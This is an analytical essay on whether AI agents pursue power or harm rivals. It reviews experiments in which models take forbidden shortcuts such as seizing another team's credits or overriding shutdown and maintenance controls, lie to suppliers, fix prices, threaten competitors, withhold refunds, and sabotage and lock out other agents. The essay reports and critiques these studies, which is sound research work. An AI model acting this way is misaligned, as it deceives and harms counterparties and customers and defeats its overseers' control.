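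In the last case, the protective robot compares the expected number of survivors under each choice. Suppose the two weaker agents are planning to build a dangerous robot, and each has a 40% chance of surviving if they go ahead. The protective robot can expect 0.8 survivors if it does nothing. If killing one agent would stop the plan and make the other completely safe, it can expect one survivor, so it kills one of them. If each agent had a 60% chance of surviving the plan, the protective robot could expect 1.2 survivors by doing nothing and would leave both alone.

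In a more competitive version, all four robots are present and the weaker agents sometimes press buttons at random. The post predicts that the first three robots would want to kill both weaker agents, while the protective robot would kill only one and use that agent's remote to switch off or change the other robots.

The example shows that killing can be the best way to pursue a kind-sounding goal, but nobody ran a simulation, and the conclusion depends on details the author chose. The protective robot counts survivors and applies no extra penalty for killing someone itself. In the example above, a penalty worth more than 0.2 of a life would stop it. The post concedes that behaviour in so small a world depends heavily on the situation, but argues that richer and more competitive worlds push agents more strongly towards the same conduct. However, the richer world in this example included remote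 controls that a robot couldn't ask for, or take without killing the owner. More ways to trade or negotiate, which the post leaves out as hard to model, might have the opposite effect.

### Learning to shoot over apples

Agents that learn by trial and error don't always find the best policy, so researchers have to observe what they do. In the best-known early example, the AI company DeepMind trained pairs of agents to play a game called Gathering (Leibo, Zambaldi et al., 2017, *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*). Players earn one point for each apple they pick up, and the apple grows back after a delay. They can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the other player from the game for a while. Hitting a rival earns no points.

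In Gathering, a robot that wants only a high score may have a reason to disable its rival, because both players pick apples from the same supply. It had no such reason when the two were solving separate chess puzzles. Suppose a player can pick up at most ten apples in 100 steps. If only ten grow in that time, two equal players get five each, and either could get five more by removing the other for all 100 steps. If 20 grow, each player can already pick up ten, so removing the rival gains nothing.

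The trained agents behaved much as this example suggests. They fired more often when apples grew back slowly, and when a hit removed the rival for longer. Far-sighted agents also fired more than short-sighted ones, since a player who stops to shoot collects the extra apples only later. When apples were very abundant, even far-sighted agents didn't learn to attack. These firing rates include shots that missed.

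Agents with larger neural networks also fired more, but they cooperated more in Leibo and colleagues' second game, Wolfpack, where two wolves can earn more by being close together when one of them catches the prey. The likely explanation is that aiming at a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples, hunting together is harder to learn than hunting alone, and a larger network makes the harder skill easier to learn. These results therefore don't show that more capable agents are generally more aggressive.

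Agents in Gathering became less aggressive when they had more stored experience to learn from. Leibo and colleagues suggest that extra experience improves a player's dodging more than its aim, so attacks become less rewarding. An agent's aggression therefore depends on how well its rival can defend itself, as in the earlier comparison of force and trade.

Leibo and colleagues also matched peaceful and aggressive agents against each other. When the results formed a social dilemma, it was usually a prisoner's dilemma, like the one Salib and Goldstein describe between humans and AI systems. *SocialJax* (2025) extends this kind of test to games with more players. It compares what an agent earns by cooperating and by defecting as the number of other cooperators changes.

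### Hiding the ladders

Disabling a rival in Gathering is only a means of getting apples, whereas in hide-and-seek one team's success is the other's failure. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated space with movable boxes and ramps. The hiders gained a point when all of them were out of sight and lost one when a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers' rewards were the reverse. Either team could lock an object in place, and only the team that locked it could unlock it. The seekers had to stay still for the first 40% of each game.

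Neither team earned any reward for using objects, but both learned to use them. After about 25 million games, the hiders were building forts out of boxes. After another 75 million, the seekers were using ramps to climb in. After ten million more, the hiders had learned to drag the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there before building a fort.

The researchers expected the contest to end there. But after 380 million games in total, the seekers had learned to climb a locked ramp onto a loose box and ride the box to the fort. They could do this because the simulation let agents push themselves along even when they weren't touching the ground. The hiders responded by locking all the boxes before building their fort.

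In another version of the game, the hiders went beyond depriving the seekers of tools and disabled the seekers themselves. The seekers earned points by collecting food, and the hiders lost as many points as the seekers gained. While the seekers still couldn't move, the hiders pushed them into a corner and walled them in with boxes. Baker and colleagues had expected the hiders to build a large fort around the food.

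This is a clear case of agents learning to trap rivals without anyone showing them how. But the rules made trapping unusually attractive, because the hiders' only goal was to make their rivals lose, and the rivals couldn't resist during the opening period. The more elaborate tactics in the main game also depended on a varied world. When there were no walls and the objects and players always started in the same places, the agents reached only two of the six stages.

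The agents also learned fairly narrow skills. Baker and colleagues gave hide-and-seek agents a new task, building a shelter around a cylinder. Despite their practice at building forts, they learned it slightly more slowly than agents with no training. Since even fort-building transferred poorly, the trapping of seekers is weak evidence about how such agents would treat rivals in other settings.

### Language models in similar worlds

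More recent experiments put language models into the same kinds of worlds. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Gallego (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro write programs to play Gathering with ten players. Gallego asked for the highest average reward per player and told the models that all ten players would run the same program. After each test, the model revised its program. In one condition it saw only the average reward, and in the other it also saw measures of efficiency, equality, sustainability and peace.

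One program written with only the reward included a combat routine that fired at players directly ahead, chased wounded ones, and fled when it was one hit from removal. A program written with the additional measures divided the apples into territories and never fired. Gallego found that fighting wasted moves that players could have used to collect apples.

The combat routine was mostly a mistake in this set-up, though it looks like aggression. Every player ran the same program and the model was asked to raise their average score, so shooting another player usually worked against the model's objective. The instructions also described the beam as a way to remove "rivals", which may have suggested fighting. Average scores were almost identical in the two conditions (3.47 and 3.53 apples per step for Claude, 4.58 and 4.59 for Gemini), so the extra measures did little to improve performance in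 this game.

In a separate test, Gallego asked Claude Opus 4.6 to find ways to cheat. Claude wrote programs that changed the game's data directly, including one method that permanently disabled rivals without aiming a beam. But Claude was asked to cheat, and Gallego found no evidence of cheating in the main experiments.

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) gave language models no goal. Their agents live on a grid, use energy at every step, and die when it runs out. The instructions describe the world and the available actions, which include sharing energy and killing another agent to steal its energy. In the harshest test, two agents start side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere. An agent that stays still uses one unit per step, so stealing the other's energy could roughly double its remaining life.

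| Model | Attacked | Attacked under "game" wording | Shared energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 83% |

The last column refers to the original wording. All the percentages are multiples of one-sixth, which suggests only six trials per condition, so small differences mean little. But the gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku is large, even though both were in the same world. Under scarcity, every model had the same opportunity to extend its life by killing, but most didn't.

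Masumori and Ikegami conclude that training on human text gives models habits that favour survival. One agent's stated reasoning, that attacking might be the only way to survive, supports this. But GPT-4o attacked much less often when the instructions called the situation a game, so its behaviour also depended on how it interpreted the scenario. In another test, the researchers told agents to fetch treasure from beyond a lethal patch of poison. GPT-4o obeyed in only a third of these trials, though it always obeyed when the path was safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro obeyed every time, yet it had killed to stay alive in half of the earlier trials. A general drive to survive is hard to reconcile with both results.

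## Whether a trained system has only the one goal

The only goal of Omohundro's chess robot is to win at chess, because he made it that way. A modern AI system gets its goals, if it has any, from training, and it may end up with several.

### Goals that would help and goals an agent would pursue

Thorstad finds two claims in Bostrom's definition of instrumental convergence. The first, which he calls Goal Realization, is that things like money or survival would raise an agent's chances of achieving many different final goals. The second, Goal Pursuit, is that many intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things. Bostrom treats the second claim as following from the first, but Thorstad uses the example of robbing a bank to show why it may not. The stolen money would serve many of his goals, but his other values stop him from taking it.

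The argument for catastrophe also depends on how far an agent would go. Thorstad hopes his employer will pay him every month, so he pursues money to some degree. Far fewer people would rob a bank for money, and hardly anyone seeks to control the world, partly because most people don't find that appealing.

A second value protects people only if it carries enough weight. In the earlier example, the chess robot had 1,000 games ahead of it and gained 95 wins by jamming its off switch. If it also valued its owner's control as much as 500 wins, it would leave the switch alone. But with a million games ahead and the same one-in-ten risk of shutdown, jamming the switch would gain 99,995 wins, so the robot would jam it. Thorstad calls this kind of misalignment "rapid swamping", because an achievable amount of one good outweighs everything else. He distinguishes it from "catastrophic underweighting",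 in which the agent gives too little weight to people's loss of control. He accepts that AI systems will have somewhat wrong goals, but thinks nobody has shown that the errors will be this large.

### Understanding a limit and caring about it

Russell imagined a superintelligent system that people ask to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It gives everyone tumours because that is the fastest way to test its drugs. Thorstad tried a version of this with GPT-4o, telling it to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer quickly. It listed sensible strategies. When he asked whether it would consider infecting everyone, it refused and explained that the point of curing cancer was to save lives and reduce suffering. He concludes that designers don't need to spell out every limit for a system that can understand requests this well.

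This is a good reply to the worry that a machine will take its instructions too literally. But a system can understand a limit without caring about it, as a con artist does with honesty. Thorstad's question also made the right answer obvious by naming the harmful plan, and GPT-4o only had to say what it would do. When the same model had to choose actions in Masumori and Ikegami's grid world, it often attacked its neighbour, though nobody could get hurt in that simulation.

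Even if a model starts out caring about such limits, hard training on a single score could gradually remove that concern. Suppose a model takes an honest approach 90% of the time and a dishonest shortcut 10% of the time. The honest approach scores 0.5 on average and the shortcut scores 1. If each round of training makes each approach more common in proportion to its score, the odds of the shortcut double every round. The model takes the shortcut 78% of the time after five rounds and 99% after ten. If the trainers catch half the shortcuts and score them zero, both approaches average 0.5 and the odds do not change.

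Real training is more complicated than this, but the example shows which values are at risk. Training on a score tends to weaken values that lower the score, but not those that leave it unchanged or raise it. How single-minded a system becomes therefore depends on what its developers measure and how often they notice cheating.

### Rewards and goals

Reinforcement learning gives a system a numerical reward for what it does and adjusts the system so that whatever led to a high reward becomes more likely. Alexander Turner, who led the work on the power-seeking theorems, has since argued that this does not justify concluding that the trained system has reward as its goal, at least for the common training methods he considered.

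Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever the robot was computing at the time, such as how to recognise rubbish and pick it up. The robot may later work out what the button does, but it still has no obvious reason to press the button itself, because doing so would train it to press the button instead of picking up rubbish. Turner now thinks language models are more likely to seek reward than he first believed, because they have read about reward before this kind of training begins. Training could then strengthen any reasoning about how to get it.

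If Turner is right, a program rewarded for winning at chess might not have winning as its final goal. That weakens the argument from Omohundro's robot to real systems, but the program could still have learned some other goal that nobody intended.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, produced several examples of this. In goal misgeneralisation, an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. An agent that just blunders about in the new setting has lost its skills instead. To separate the two formally, Langosco and colleagues consider the path τ that the agent takes and compare two probabilities. One, p_agt(τ), is the probability of that path for agents that each pursue some reward. The other, p_dev(τ), is its probability for mechanical policies that don't pursue anything. Goal misgeneralisation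 occurs when the agent earns little of the intended reward and, on average,

p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ)

The best-known case is the CoinRun agent, which ran past the coin to the end of the level. In another experiment, an agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, which left open whether colour or shape mattered. When it then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, it went to the gem 89% of the time.

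A third experiment bears directly on instrumental goals. An agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up a key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. In new mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, which only delayed its reward. Unlike Thorstad, who won't pursue money in a way that would be useful to him, the agent pursued keys it didn't need.

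Thorstad replies that such examples involve very simple systems. He cites GPT-4o's answer that hoarding keys would be counterproductive, and he expects broader training to make these errors rarer. One of Langosco and colleagues' results supports him. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem in CoinRun. But the researchers knew that they had to vary the coin's position. GPT-4o also had the information that the game awarded points for chests, while the smaller agent had to learn this from its rewards. A language model's developers can describe their aims to it in words, but they also train it with rewards that may fit several goals.

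Greater ability doesn't necessarily help either. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* considers a system that plans using a model of how the world works. Improving that model would make the system more competent in new settings, which could make matters worse if it were pursuing the wrong goal.

### Whether coherent choice implies a goal

Omohundro expected capable systems to turn themselves into expected-utility maximisers, whatever goals training produces. The AI researcher Rohin Shah objected that maximising expected utility doesn't imply having a goal in the ordinary sense. Grace (2021) sets out his argument in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* before replying to it. A robot that lies on the floor and twitches perfectly maximises a utility function that gives 1 if the robot does exactly what it in fact does in each situation, and 0 otherwise.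 We can construct a function like this for any system, however it behaves. So we can't predict whether a system will resist shutdown or gather resources just from knowing that it maximises some utility function.

Grace accepts the logic but thinks the conclusion overlooks that a system can be internally inconsistent even if an observer could make sense of its behaviour. She imagines a software assistant that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership with morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for going only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for a worse membership than the original $5 one. An observer could suppose that the assistant wanted exactly this sequence. But if it actually prefers better memberships and lower costs, and weighs them differently each time, both the assistant and its makers have a reason to change its behaviour.

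The change is more likely to produce an assistant that is better at saving money than one that values a peculiar sequence of purchases. Grace concludes that pressure for coherence pushes systems to pursue goals more effectively, but she doesn't know how strongly. The pressure can't be very strong in people, who remain inconsistent after hundreds of thousands of years.

*There are no coherence theorems*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, challenges an earlier step. The theorem of von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern shows that an agent's preferences fit a utility function if and only if they satisfy four conditions. It has nothing to do with exploitation, though Omohundro credited it with showing that anyone who doesn't maximise expected utility can be exploited. One of the conditions, completeness, requires that, given any two options, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent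 between them.

Preferences can fail this condition without being foolish. Suppose someone can't choose between a Fabergé egg and a lost wedding album. If they were exactly indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer it. If they still can't choose, their preferences are incomplete. Now suppose they own the egg and the dollar. A trader could try to exploit them by offering the album for both, and then the egg alone for the album. Each swap would seem acceptable, but together they would leave the owner a dollar poorer. The owner can prevent this by never taking anything worse than an option they have already turned down. The essay shows that an agent that knows which trades are coming and can plan ahead never has to act against its preferences to follow this rule.

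An AI system could care about both winning and its owner's authority, with no fixed rate of exchange between them, and still not lose anything to clever traders. Even if pressure for coherence did produce a true expected-utility maximiser, its utility function could still include many things, because coherence would only make the system's trade-offs consistent.

### How far a prompt can change the answers

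Theory doesn't settle what training produces, so researchers have tried to measure it. In *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (2025), Yufei He and colleagues asked whether language models trained by reinforcement learning are more likely to pursue instrumental goals. Their benchmark, InstrumentalEval, has 76 written scenarios in six categories, such as avoiding shutdown, copying oneself and evading monitoring.

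Hoscilowicz (2026), in *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, used the benchmark to measure how much a short addition to the prompt changes the results. He tested Qwen3 models with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters, each in a raw "Base" version, an "Instruct" version trained to follow instructions and a "Thinking" version trained for longer reasoning. One addition encouraged the model to stay able to act until it finished the task. The other told it to be transparent, accept being overridden, and not deceive, resist shutdown or copy itself. GPT-5.2 then judged whether each response proposed or endorsed instrumental behaviour.

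| Model | Prompt encouraging it | Prompt forbidding it |
|---|---|---|
| 4B Base | 65.9% | 23.5% |
| 4B Instruct | 71.8% | 4.2% |
| 4B Thinking | 81.7% | 9.9% |
| 30B Base | 60.0% | 25.4% |
| 30B Instruct | 81.7% | 2.8% |
| 30B Thinking | 73.2% | 4.2% |

The prompt affected the behaviour far more than the size or version of the model did. This does not fit well with the idea that the model pursues one fixed goal whatever the user says. It also means that a malicious user can bring out the behaviour as easily as a careful one can suppress it, which Hoscilowicz considers a particular problem for models that anyone can download and modify.

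The comparison between the Thinking and Instruct versions comes closest to addressing He and colleagues' question. The Thinking version gave more instrumental responses in three of the four comparisons, but Hoscilowicz didn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. Some of the gaps are also tiny, such as the one between 2.8% and 4.2%, which is a single response. Hoscilowicz advises against interpreting differences of a few points.

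None of the prompts was neutral, so the figures don't show how the models behave when the prompt doesn't push them either way. The forbidding prompt also listed much of what the judge was looking for, so the test largely measures obedience. As in Malmqvist's tic-tac-toe experiment, the models only wrote answers, so none of them had to give anything up to obey.

### Taking a forbidden shortcut at work

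In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) had ten models carry out seven office-style computing tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. In one task, a team is about to run out of cloud-computing credits. The model can scale back the team's services and ask for an extension, or take credits from another team without the finance department's approval. Other shortcuts involved disabling a shutdown control or using someone else's account. A program checked the final state of the files and services to see what the model had done.

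Each task came in eight versions, and each model tried every version three times, for a total of 1,680 runs. The models took the shortcut in 86 of them, or 5.1%.

| Version of the task | Runs with the shortcut, out of 210 |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden | 4 |
| Forbidden, and the model is monitored | 6 |
| Rule is vague | 14 |
| Forbidden, and success is critical | 4 |
| Forbidden, and the stakes are existential | 3 |
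| Shortcut allowed | 17 |
| Shortcut allowed but useless | 1 |
| Forbidden, and the official procedure can't succeed | 37 |

When the shortcut was allowed, the models took it 17 times if it helped with the task and once if it didn't. Telling them that success was critical made no difference, but blocking the official procedure raised the number of times they took it from 4 to 37. Even then, they didn't take it in 173 of 210 runs, usually leaving the task unfinished. A system whose only goal was to finish the task would have taken the shortcut whenever it found one that worked.

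Gemini 3 Flash took the shortcut in 17.3% of its runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 16.7%, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 never did. In one version of the credits task, GPT-5.5 reported that the team was still 500 credits short and stopped. In the same position, GLM-5.1 took 500 credits from the other team and wrote that the finance department would sort it out later.

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues then retested the two Gemini models on the three tasks with the most shortcuts, with the official procedure blocked. The models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. A general reminder to report problems and not break policy cut this to 4, as did either a specific rule in the prompt or an approved way to report that the task was blocked. Most of the remaining cases came from Gemini 3 Flash.

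Some of these cases are good evidence that a model can recognise a limit without keeping to it. Gemini 3.1 Pro once took another team's credits, returned them because of the ban on transfers, then decided that the credits were an internal resource and took them again. On another task, it overrode the maintenance controls and finished the job before properly reporting that maintenance had blocked its work.

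The overall rate is only a rough measure of misconduct. Eighteen of the 86 cases come from versions that allowed the shortcut, and a later review found three that were probably scoring errors. The rate is far below many of those in CheatBench, but the two aren't directly comparable because CheatBench tested newer models and didn't forbid the shortcut in its main board-game tests.

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues point out that the results also don't confirm instrumental convergence. The results show that some models take a useful shortcut to finish an assigned task, but not that models with very different final goals would seek the same things. The tasks were short and had no lasting consequences, and the team that lost its credits was only an entry in a file, so it couldn't object or take them back.

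## How language models treat rivals

In the office tasks, the team whose cloud credits a model took was only an entry in a file, so it couldn't respond. In 2026, two companies gave language models rivals that were able to respond. Andon Labs, which tests AI systems by having them run businesses, put several models in the same simulated market. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had AI agents set prices against one another and compete for control of a server.

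### A year with a vending machine

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* describes the basic test, in which a model runs a simulated vending machine in San Francisco for a year. The model starts with $500 and pays $2 a day for the location. It looks for wholesalers, negotiates with them by email, stocks the machine, sets prices and answers customers who want refunds. Some suppliers overcharge or change the terms after a deal, and even a reliable one may go out of business. A run takes between 3,000 and 6,000 messages.

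The model is instructed to maximise its profits and told that only its bank balance at the end of the year will count. This goal is unbounded in that a higher balance is always better and the score includes no penalty for lying or harming others. But it is bounded in time, so the model has no reason to seek an advantage that would help it only after the year ends.

In the competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, several models run machines at the same location. They can email, trade with and pay one another, and each has its own score. According to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, the models knew that their rivals were also AIs, but human pseudonyms hid which model was which.

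A model that wants only a high balance has no reason to mind a rival's success, except that the rival may take its customers. The instructions may have given models a stronger reason. *Andon Labs*, a set of notes on Anthropic's model assessments, quotes the instructions for a contest with an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. According to them, only the most profitable agents could continue after the year, and the others "will be shut down". Under that rule, holding back a leading rival can be worth as much as earning more. The rule also threatens the model's survival, so the contest tests more than the pursuit of profit. Running the same models with only that rule removed would show how much difference it makes.

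### Making and breaking price agreements

The contest in July 2026 included OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, a Chinese model. TechFeed gives their final balances as about $7,400, $7,000 and $3,200. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) credits Opus 5 with $11,182 in the contest, but Andon Labs' leaderboard shows this was its average when it ran a machine alone.

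According to Inc. Russia, a business magazine, Sol was paying $1.50 a bottle when it proposed that nobody sell drinks for less than $2.15. Once its rivals agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight, and the next day it lowered its price to $2.14 too. Sol then complained to the contest's management and asked it to fine or disqualify Opus 5, although Sol had broken the agreement first.

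To see why Sol might do this, suppose 30 people a day buy a bottle from the cheapest machine, and they split equally if several machines tie for the lowest price.

| Prices | Sol's profit for the day |
|---|---|
| All three charge $2.15 | 10 × $0.65 = $6.50 |
| Sol charges $2.14 and the others $2.15 | 30 × $0.64 = $19.20 |
| All three charge $2.14 | 10 × $0.64 = $6.40 |
| All three charge $1.50 | $0 |

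Sol gains $12.70 on the first day it breaks the agreement. If its rivals then match its price, it earns ten cents a day less than under the agreement, and the gain would take 127 days to disappear. If they sell at cost instead, it earns $6.50 a day less, and the gain is gone within two days. Opus 5's mild response therefore made breaking the agreement profitable.

TechRepublic reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces across all the runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one. These counts don't show which model was most likely to break an agreement, because they don't account for how many agreements each one made. Opus 5 proposed or joined price agreements in all six of its runs, so it had many chances to break them.

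A model that communicates more also tends to make more agreements. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 sent other agents about six times as many emails as Claude Opus 4.8. In a separate set of business simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. The number of emails explains only part of the difference, because Fable 5 also proposed coordination in a share of its emails more than twice as high as Opus 4.8's.

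Breaking a price agreement harms rivals but can help customers, who pay less when the agreement collapses. So a model that kept all its price agreements might do more harm overall than one that broke them.

Some of the conduct was more clearly aimed at rivals. Opus 5 offered them discounted wholesale goods if they kept their retail prices where it wanted them, and threatened a price war if they refused. The early version of Mythos Preview made a competitor dependent on it for stock, then threatened to cut off the supply unless it could dictate the competitor's prices. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* describes an earlier contest in which Claude Opus 4.6 sent competitors to expensive suppliers and denied it several simulated months later. Sending them to those suppliers was sabotage in the economists' sense, because it raised the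 rivals' costs without improving Opus 4.6's own business.

### When agreements hold, customers pay

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) includes a simpler pricing game. Three to eight agents each bought the same product wholesale for 10 and tried to maximise their own profit from selling it. In the standard version, called Bertrand competition, customers buy from the cheapest seller. In theory, if the game is played only once, the price falls to the wholesale cost, because at any higher price a seller could win every customer by charging slightly less than the others.

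Anthropic's agents began colluding almost immediately when they had a private channel. In the first round, one agent argued that a price war "just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round the agents had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

Repeated rounds can make this the best strategy for a seller who cares only about profit. Suppose that *n* sellers share a total profit of M per round. One of them can take almost all of M once by undercutting the others, but everyone then sells at cost for ever. With a discount factor of γ, keeping the agreement is better if

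(M / n) / (1 − γ) > M, which means γ > 1 − 1/n

The discount factor has to be above 0.67 with three sellers and above 0.875 with eight. Far-sighted sellers therefore have more reason to cooperate with one another, as in the earlier comparison of trade and force, but here their gain comes from the customers. If 30 customers a round each pay 15 for a product that costs the seller 10, they pay a total of 150 above cost, and each of three sellers gets 50 of it.

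Anthropic found that the agents still colluded when they couldn't communicate directly, by matching one another's prices to the penny on a public listings board. Equal prices alone don't prove collusion, since sellers in fierce competition also end up charging the same, so the better test is how far the price stays above 10.

The agents' similarity may also have made collusion easier, because agents that think alike can settle on a common price without discussing it. In another of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents independently gave a new branch of their code the same name. But similarity hurt Anthropic's agents in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where they all adopted the same strategy and defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards. Repeating the pricing game with models from several developers would show how much the collusion depends on similarity.

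Agents can also harm their rivals without any hostile plan. Anthropic asked agents to manage jobs on a system with limited capacity. When they had no other way to coordinate, they wrote programs that requested access up to 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs. Each agent was only trying to finish its own work, like the fishing fleets that together caused a stock to collapse.

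A profit goal does not always lead to collusion either. According to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), none of the three models in its September contest colluded. Claude Opus 5.5 considered colluding about thirty times and rejected it each time, whereas Opus 5 had colluded in every run. Differences in the rivals may explain some of this, but the change from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 suggests that training matters a good deal.

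### Lying to suppliers without a rival

The solo version of Vending-Bench is a useful comparison because the goal is still profit but there are no rivals. The table shows the average final balances of the three September models.

| Model | Running a machine alone | In the contest |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 |

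All three models earned less when they had competitors, but they lied to suppliers even when they had none. In one solo run, Opus 5.5 cut the prices it had paid by about 21% and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged those lower prices for months. It had actually dealt with that distributor for about three weeks. In another solo run, it was paying $1.35 for a soda but told a second supplier that it paid $1.00, a price it had requested from the first supplier but not received. The second supplier matched the false price.

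Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the model had the correct figure in front of it or its reasoning showed that it had made the number up. By this standard, GPT-6 Sol was the first GPT model that Andon Labs had seen lie to suppliers. It also kept goods that a supplier had forgotten to charge for. Grok 4.7 went further and recorded in its notes a policy of hiding duplicate shipments.

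The models told these lies while working alone, so rivalry can't be necessary for them. The suppliers had goods the model needed, and a false quote could persuade them to sell for less, but they weren't in the model's way. Suppose a model needs 1,000 cans and claims to pay $1.00 each when the real price is $1.35. It saves $350 if the supplier believes it and pays the usual price if the supplier doesn't. Unless a supplier can check the claim and refuse to deal with a liar, a model whose only goal is to increase its balance loses nothing by lying.

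Lying works less well on a sceptical listener. Anthropic tested this by having a model choose between options, such as two routes, using reports from four scripted scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. Nobody warned the model that a source might be unreliable, but it could detect the lies because the scouts' reports overlapped. Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time even at higher rates of lying, while the accuracy of two smaller Claude Sonnet models fell to 62%. A false quote would therefore probably work better on some models than on others.

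Customers also lost money in the July contest. Opus 5 paid them only $8.54 in refunds across six runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 and still finished ahead. The difference was about $108 a run, which is small compared with a final balance of $7,000. In one run, Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring refund emails would save money and carried no clear penalty.

It is hard to tell whether misconduct makes a model more successful. GPT-6 Astra never lied, according to Andon Labs, and had the highest solo average, $15,515. Fable 5 lied to a supplier and proposed cartels, but finished behind both rivals. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), however, found that Opus 4.8 behaved better than earlier Claude models and earned less. These models also differ in how well they negotiate and plan, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of honesty. A better test would run one model many times and instruct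 it not to make false statements in half of the runs.

### Permission, simulation and missing penalties

In the vending contest that included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, the models were instructed to do whatever it took to maximise their balances. GPT-5.5 quoted real prices to its suppliers, refunded its customers and earned more than Opus 4.7, which invented quotes and paid no refunds. The wording didn't force any of the models to cheat, but it may have encouraged some by sounding like permission, as similar wording may have done in Malmqvist's tic-tac-toe experiment.

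An explicit rule might have more effect. TechRepublic describes a separate test, the Manager Coercion Benchmark, in which telling models not to coerce others reduced the worst escalation in every model tested. Adding a similar rule against lying to the vending contest would test whether models lie because they think the user wants them to. If a model kept lying despite the rule, that explanation would be much less likely.

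The models also knew that they were in a simulation. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because "customers are part of the simulation anyway". That reasoning was sensible because the customers weren't real, so the model's refusal to give refunds is weaker evidence of how it would treat real customers.

But knowing that nobody would get hurt doesn't explain everything Fable 5 did. In one run it called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later considered proposing it as "market stabilization" with "plausible deniability". It refused to commit insurance fraud even when the researchers tried to make it. If it had thought nothing in a simulation mattered, it would have had no reason to refuse. Andon Labs speculates that the model's limits depend on how easily someone could detect an offence rather than on how much harm it would do. Researchers could test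 this by giving a model two opportunities for the same fraud, with an auditor present in only one.

Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, argues that people can usually tell a game from real life but that nobody has shown that current models can. He is right that an artificial setting is no reason to dismiss the results, but it does limit what they show, because a model that can tell the difference might behave much better in a real shop. The company has also started *Make Me a Million-Bench*, in which models think up real businesses with real customers and compete to make the most profit. Eight of the businesses on its page had made no more than four sales each, and all eight were losing money.

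Weak enforcement is probably the easiest part of the setting to change. The contest's management answered every complaint with the same automatic message and never acted. Opus 5 recognised that price-fixing might violate the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, but later proposed similar arrangements. In the bottled-water example, breaking the agreement gained Sol $12.70 on the first day. If management caught half of all violations, a fine of more than $25.40 would outweigh that gain on average. Running the contest with and without the fine would help to distinguish a model that only maximises money from one that avoids breaking promises on principle, since the fine would change only the first model's behaviour.

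To test whether the goal has to be unbounded, Andon Labs would need a different change, such as telling a model that only the first $5,000 of its final balance counts. A model that normally finishes with $10,000 would have little to gain from one more false quote, unless it was at risk of finishing below $5,000. If it lied just as often, the lack of a limit would probably not be the cause, and a general habit of hard bargaining would explain the lies better.

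### Three copies with incompatible tasks

Anthropic saw the most hostile behavior in an experiment with a bounded goal. It told three copies of the same model to rewrite the same software service's backend, each in a different programming language. None of the copies knew at first that the others existed. They worked for four hours, and Anthropic ran 120 such episodes for each model it tested.

Each of these tasks alone would have had a clear end. The three copies came into conflict because they were working on the same program, so one could succeed only by replacing the others' work. Omohundro's chess robot, by contrast, comes into conflict with people because it always seeks more.

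Anthropic found that every model quickly assumed the other agents were obstructing it on purpose and began to sabotage them. The agents shut down one another's programs, locked one another out and disguised their own activity. They could do many of these things because they had administrator access to the shared machine. With fewer permissions, they might have had the same goals and suspicions but been much less able to act on them.

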